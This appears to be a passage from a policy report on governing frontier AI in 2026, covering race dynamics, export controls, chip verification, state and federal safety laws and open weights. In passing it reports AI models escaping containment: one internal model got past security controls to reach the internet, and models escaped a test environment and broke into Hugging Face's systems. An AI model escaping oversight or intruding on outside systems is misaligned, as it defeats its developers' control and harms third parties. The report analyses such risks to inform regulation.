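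Now suppose a third developer publishes the weights of an equally dangerous model. Both companies lose 3 whatever they do, and their own releases add no further danger. Each gets 5 − 3 = 2 whether both wait or both release. Waiting no longer protects anyone, but a company that waits alone still loses most of its customers, so one open release can lead several closed companies to stop holding back their own models.

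Real companies face this choice repeatedly, so they can make their caution depend on what others do, as Anthropic does in its two conditional promises. These promises can work only if each company can see how careful the others are, and Anthropic expects that in many cases it won't have enough information to tell. Unlike a release, a company's use of a model to speed up its own research is not public.

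A joint promise might help, and on 29 September 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed one, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a one-page text with four levels of checks on each company, including outside reviews and independent board-level supervision. President Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. Signatories face no set penalty for releasing early, so the accord changes their incentives little unless they fear public embarrassment. None of the Chinese developers of leading open-weight models signed.

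### Can restraint pay?

In the example, a reward of just over 1 for waiting would make waiting the better choice in every case. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that such rewards exist. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes asking new employees to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice had attracted them to Anthropic. After a few had done this, those companies almost always became much more interested in the practice. He sees a similar effect with customers and the media, and calls the result a "Race to the Top".

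The same essay announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model until at least January 2027 to improve security and safety. Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on better models. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that no incident prompted the decision. OpenAI's delay in September was a response to one of its internal models getting past security controls and reaching the internet without permission.

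Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened despite the delay, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. One morning's trading in a newly listed company doesn't establish that investors reward caution, and a six-week delay costs much less than an open-ended pause. The 14-day wait is also far shorter than the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants for the whole industry, which suggests how much restraint Anthropic thinks it can sustain alone.

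The essay acknowledges another difficulty with Amodei's argument. A leading company has more influence over its rivals, but by staying in the lead it also speeds up the whole field. Nolan reports that several prominent safety researchers have broken with Anthropic in recent months, and that some think the company has brought the industry closer to AI that improves itself without human guidance.

Two clearer advantages of self-governance are that companies learn about their models first and can act quickly. OpenAI restricted work on Astra within a day of its finding, and Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and the limits on it together. No outside agency could have judged either model without the company's help. Speed is now a weaker argument for self-governance, because the US government forced two models offline in one evening in June 2026. However, that order also depended on a report from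 a company.

But a company that knows about a danger may still not act on it. Basu cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Outsiders learned of the warnings only afterwards, too late to act on them.

After three years of meetings with the field, Boulanin and colleagues concluded in 2025 that self-governance "will not be sufficient" to deal with the risks in time. They found that the major companies routinely take steps against misuse, but inconsistently and with uneven openness. They regard AI risk as a collective action problem and want governments to set minimum standards for everyone. The record since then supports their conclusion. Anthropic, which scores highest in the newest comparison, now states in its own policy that third-party oversight of all relevant developers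 is probably the best way to carry out its recommendations.

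## How can export controls and voluntary measures be combined?

Export controls work best on chips, and voluntary measures on models that developers have not yet released. Governments and developers can cover more of the routes by which AI spreads if they use both, but published research, released weights and distillation will still be poorly covered.

| Route of spread | What export controls can do | What other measures can do | Coverage |
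|---|---|---|---|
| Chip purchase | Require licences by item, buyer and use | Sellers' checks on customers, location checks | Good for direct sales, weaker for smuggling |
| Rented computing | Require licences for chips that will serve certain foreign customers | Cloud providers' identity checks | Partial |
| Published research | Little, because American law generally exempts it | Outreach, review boards, leaving out details | Poor |
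| Released weights | Little once the weights are public | Filtering training data, testing before release | Poor |
| Access to a hosted model | Disputed, though officials did it in June 2026 | Customer checks, refusals, monitoring, bans | Partial |
| Distillation | No clear rule | Terms of use, limits on bulk use | Poor |
| Theft of weights | Punish later transfers | Computer security, staff vetting | Uncertain |

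The risk of theft is hard to judge because companies publish little about their defences. Belfield (2024) wrote in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that no AI company had yet reached the third of five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND. A company at that level can probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal staff, but not a leading state's hackers.

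Congress has worked on two of the other routes. In May 2026 the Senate unanimously passed a bill to reward people who report illegal chip exports to BIS (Office of Sen. Mark R. Warner's *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (2026)). In July, members of both parties introduced a bill that would let AI companies share information about distillation (Office of Sen. Adam Schiff's *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (2026)). If it passed, a company could learn that a suspicious customer had already tried its competitors.

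### A protein-design model from laboratory to market

Suppose a group at an American university trains a model to design new proteins, such as enzymes that break down plastic. The same ability might help someone design a toxin.

The group rents 64 H100s for 30 days. The cloud company decides whether to accept the customer, and the group decides what data to use. Neither needs a licence. The November 2026 chip rule concerns large rentals by companies from China and other embargoed countries. The 64 H100s have a combined TPP of about 1 million, a twelfth of the rule's limit. A small Chinese company that rented this many abroad would, on its own, stay well below the limit. If the chips run at 40% of their top speed, training takes about 6.6 × 10^22 operations, far too few to meet the thresholds in American laws on advanced AI. The main safeguard at this stage is therefore the group's voluntary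 choice to leave data on dangerous viruses and toxins out of training, and another group with the same budget could include it.

The group then writes a paper and decides what to publish, though a journal's editors may ask for changes. American export law generally exempts the work if the group intends to publish it and is free to do so, while a European group would first have to check it for controlled technology. If the researchers signed the protein designers' pledge of 2024, they have promised to evaluate the risks. The university's review board can advise them to leave out any tests on toxins, but a skilled reader may still be able to rebuild the model from the rest of the paper.

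Next, the group decides whether to release the weights. This is again mostly its own choice, because weights that anyone can download and share are generally exempt from export controls. It could test the model first, or do as Google DeepMind did with AlphaFold 3 and give the weights only to academics who apply. If it publishes them, nobody can recall the copies, and users can train the model on the data that the group left out.

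Finally, a start-up sells access to the model over the internet and decides who gets an account. BIS has usually treated such access as a service rather than an export, but a reply that contains controlled technology might count as an export. It is also illegal for an American company to knowingly help a biological weapons programme. The Commerce Department could send the start-up a letter like the one Anthropic received. The start-up can verify customers, keep records and refuse designs that resemble known toxins, but a customer with a false identity and a harmless-looking request would still pass these checks.

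A customer also needs DNA to make the protein, so the DNA supplier has the last chance to stop a dangerous order. Many suppliers compare orders with known dangerous sequences, but a new design may do the same harm with a different sequence, and some suppliers don't screen at all.

If the university group has published the weights, anyone the start-up refuses can run the model on their own computer. The university and the start-up should decide together whether to publish the weights before the start-up invests in customer checks. They could publish the paper, keep the weights private and give verified scientists free access online. This would preserve most of the model's scientific value, although outsiders could not freely inspect or adapt it.

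### Changing the export control regimes

Several proposals would change export controls to give researchers and companies clearer instructions. Writing for SIPRI, Brockmann suggests that states declare which uses of AI should trigger controls and which, such as fully autonomous weapons, deserve especially strict treatment. A government could do this soon, without waiting for others. Its licensing officers would have grounds to refuse an export licence for a model meant for such a weapon, and universities would know what to look for in a contract. However, states disagree about autonomous weapons, so a buyer could turn to a supplier in a more permissive country.

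Brockmann also wants governments to publish guidance on the "required" and "specially designed" tests. Of his suggestions, this would take the least effort and help outreach most. The protein group would benefit directly.

Another, less promising suggestion is to add sensitive technologies such as facial recognition to the Wassenaar or EU list, with technical parameters that exporters could check. Wassenaar members need Russia's consent to add an entry, and the 2020 American entry for geospatial software showed how easily programmers can avoid a precise description. Facial recognition software that is already public would normally remain exempt.

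The last suggestion is to extend military end-use controls beyond embargoed countries to other high-risk destinations and users. A government could then stop the sale of a general-purpose model to an abusive army that is not under embargo, which it often can't do now. This would strengthen the government's legal power only over sellers who know their buyers, so it would not affect downloads.

*Reforming Export Control Regimes* proposes forward-looking risk assessments, regular reviews and a structured role for outsiders, such as companies and researchers, within the existing institutions. Regular reviews could be valuable because Wassenaar still uses its 2005 formula for computers. But reviews can only recommend changes, which every member would still have to approve. Outsiders would bring technical knowledge that officials lack, but some would be chipmakers with an interest in where the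 next threshold is set, so the regimes would need conflict-of-interest rules.

Belfield proposes a much stronger link between chip controls and safety standards. An international agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), would certify each country's rules for AI developers, and only certified countries could import the most advanced chips. A government could similarly limit the chips available to a company that refused oversight. Developers would then have a reason to accept safety rules even if their competitors were less careful.

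This would work only while developers need those chips. Belfield writes that the plan would be much less compelling if algorithms improved significantly, as they have since. China, which makes its own chips and publishes strong models, also has less to gain from joining than a country that does neither.

### Chips that prove where they are or what they did

Some engineers want to build checks into the chips themselves. A government could then approve more exports and rely less on what buyers promise. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rated 20 hardware-related measures by how close they were to use. The most relevant are these:

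| What the chip would show or do | Readiness in April 2026 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Show its location by answering timed signals | Near-term, using software | Does not show who is using it |
| Show which program it ran, using a protected area of the chip | Needs research | Existing versions did not cover many chips working together |
| Count the operations it performs | Needs research | No working prototype |
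| Record how a model was trained | Needs research | No secure and efficient method yet |
| Slow down or stop without a valid licence | Needs research | Buyers may reject a foreign off-switch |
| Train a model only if several parties approve | Speculative | No prototype |

Location checks are the most practical option. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain over several years. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group, argues that such checks would let BIS approve more exports without allowing more smuggling. That is plausible, but the checks would not stop a customer in China from remotely using a chip that stays in Malaysia.

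The Chip Security Act would require checks of this kind. A 2025 draft allowed several methods, including site audits, certificates from American companies and timed signals (House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025)). The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill in March 2026, a week after the Supermicro indictment (Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026)). In July, the bill's supporters expected the Senate to add it to the annual defence bill (Office of Sen. Banks' *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026)).

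Cloud companies can already learn something about how customers use rented chips from ordinary records of power use and network traffic. In one set of tests that Ansari describes, software used such data to recognise AI training with 95% accuracy. Nobody has systematically tested the software against customers who disguise their work. It may also be unable to tell a language model from a recommender system, which the November 2026 rule exempts.

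Counting operations on the chip would give better evidence, but Ansari cites an estimate that the feature would take 18 months to four years to develop and the chips another four years to spread widely. A programme that began in December 2026 would therefore finish between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Until then, developers could keep using the millions of chips that lack the feature.

States would also have to trust the hardware. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe a separate processor, sealed in a tamper-proof case, that checks what an AI chip does. An international body would oversee the factories and examine perhaps one device in every 1,000. If someone tampered with n devices, the chance of examining at least one of them would be:

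chance of detection = 1 − 0.999^n

The chance is 63% for 1,000 altered devices, under 10% for 100, and 0.1% for one. Aarne and Petrie warn that one compromised device may be enough to extract a powerful model, so sampling is more useful against a secret training cluster than against theft. They therefore propose several other layers of inspection. They also accept that some people would still get small amounts of unregistered computing power, which is all the protein group needs.

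### State laws that enforce a company's own rules

California, New York and Illinois have backed voluntary safety frameworks with law. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of advanced models to publish and follow a framework that explains how they protect unreleased weights. A company that breaks its own framework or misleads the public about following it can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million. The law also protects whistleblowers.

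The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The law requires developers with over $500 million in annual revenue to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Illinois's SB 315, which takes effect at the same time, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026).

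These laws make companies' promises more credible but not stricter. Under SB 53, a company can weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Penalties for breaking a promise may even encourage companies to promise less. A $1 million penalty is also only 0.2% of annual revenue for a company with $500 million in sales. Audits should help more, because auditors can check facts that companies would otherwise report themselves.

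The laws also miss some important models. SB 53, as enacted, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. This excludes some of the leading Claude models of 2026 and the protein model, which took about 1/1,500 as many operations.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other advocacy groups complained to the Senate that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to". They asked for government-set safety standards and compulsory independent audits.

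### Federal bills that would regulate models directly

Three federal proposals would go further by letting the government block dangerous models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them as they stood on 4 December 2026. None of the three is law, and none would override stronger state laws.

| Proposal | Who would test models | Power over models | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
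| FRONTIER Act | Independent organisations | Government can block dangerous models, but no binding federal safety standards | Revised House bill |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Government approval before release | Senate bill, introduced on 3 December |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside companies | Government safety standards, and power to block release | House discussion draft |

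The FRONTIER Act has changed the most. When Republican Jay Obernolte introduced it in July, it had Democratic support and would have set national standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). According to a summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026), the maximum penalty would be $1 million per violation per day, far more than under the state laws. Democrat Lori Trahan's revised version leaves stronger state laws in place, but Obernolte has not formally joined it.

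The SAFE AI Act is the only proposal with formal support from both parties, though it has just one Republican sponsor. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), its sponsors promise civil penalties and emergency powers. Officials could also limit how quickly a developer's models become more capable. Most measures would start after 18 months, but the emergency powers would begin almost at once.

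The draft would require tests before a company uses a model internally, as well as before release. That matters because some dangers appear before any customer has access. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that rules about public release do too little about such failures, which come from how a developer contains its models.

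Direct regulation would avoid the main legal problem of the June 2026 order, because officials wouldn't have to argue that using a model online is an export. They could restrict a dangerous model for everyone without having to separate foreigners from Americans. A law that required approval before release could also apply to open weights, which export controls generally exempt once they are public. Developers might challenge such a law in court as censorship before publication.

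No American law of this kind would stop Moonshot from publishing another model in Beijing. The protein group and its start-up would probably not be covered either, since the original FRONTIER Act's sponsors wanted to cover only the handful of companies with the most advanced models. Lawmakers worried about biological weapons would need a separate test for specialised models, based on what they can do rather than their size.

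The proposed bills will also lapse if Congress does not pass them before its term ends on 3 January 2027, and their sponsors will probably have to reintroduce them.

### When enforcement makes people less open

Enforcement can damage the trust that outreach depends on. Governments could limit this damage by letting researchers consult advisers who don't investigate cases. They can also lower penalties for people who report their own mistakes, as BIS already does. But no adviser could promise to ignore a deliberate transfer to a weapons programme.

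Companies face a similar problem when they show unreleased models to the government. According to the Center for American Progress, a think tank, OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 for officials in June 2026 under the voluntary scheme and launched it broadly only after the administration approved. In August, five Democratic senators complained that the standards for judging models were opaque (Office of Sen. Kirsten Gillibrand's *Gillibrand, Schiff, And Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026)).

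If a developer can't tell which findings will delay its product, it has a reason to search less thoroughly for problems or share fewer of them. Publishing the criteria for a delay would reduce that incentive. A legal duty to report serious findings would also help, because a company could no longer avoid trouble by keeping quiet.

### Would restricting open weights make AI safer?

Restrictions on open-weight models can also undermine efforts to monitor AI use. Gomes (2026) argues in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that if governments restrict these models without offering an alternative, users will move to informal channels or to suppliers outside Western regulation. Officials would then know less about how people use AI. Poorer countries would lose most, because few can train their own models and many rely on adapting published ones.

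Gomes's evidence for this is indirect. It includes chip smuggling and a survey in which 69% of organisations suspected or knew that employees used forbidden AI tools. Both show that people evade restrictions, but neither measures what happens when a government restricts open weights. People who run a downloaded model on their own computers are already hard to observe, so switching suppliers may not make them much less visible.

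Supporters of restricting open weights argue that they make safeguards easy to remove and that a release cannot be reversed. Gomes cites an experiment in which researchers undid a model's safety training with ten examples, for less than $0.20. They also did this to a closed model, through OpenAI's own service for customising models, so Gomes concludes that restricting open weights does not address the underlying weakness. But a company that runs such a service can inspect the customer's examples and refuse the job, which a publisher of open weights cannot do.

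A restriction's effect depends mainly on which models are already public. If an American developer withholds a model weaker than Kimi K3, people can download K3 instead, and the United States loses influence without becoming safer. If the withheld model can do something dangerous that no public model can, users have no equal substitute until another developer catches up. Even a few months of delay could give DNA suppliers time to improve their screening.

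Developers could therefore compare each new model with the best public ones before releasing its weights, and hold back only those that add a serious danger. For these models, Gomes's middle course of offering subsidised access through monitored cloud services seems the most practical. Legitimate users in poorer countries would have less reason to look elsewhere, but they would depend on a foreign provider that could cut them off, as Anthropic's customers learned in June 2026.
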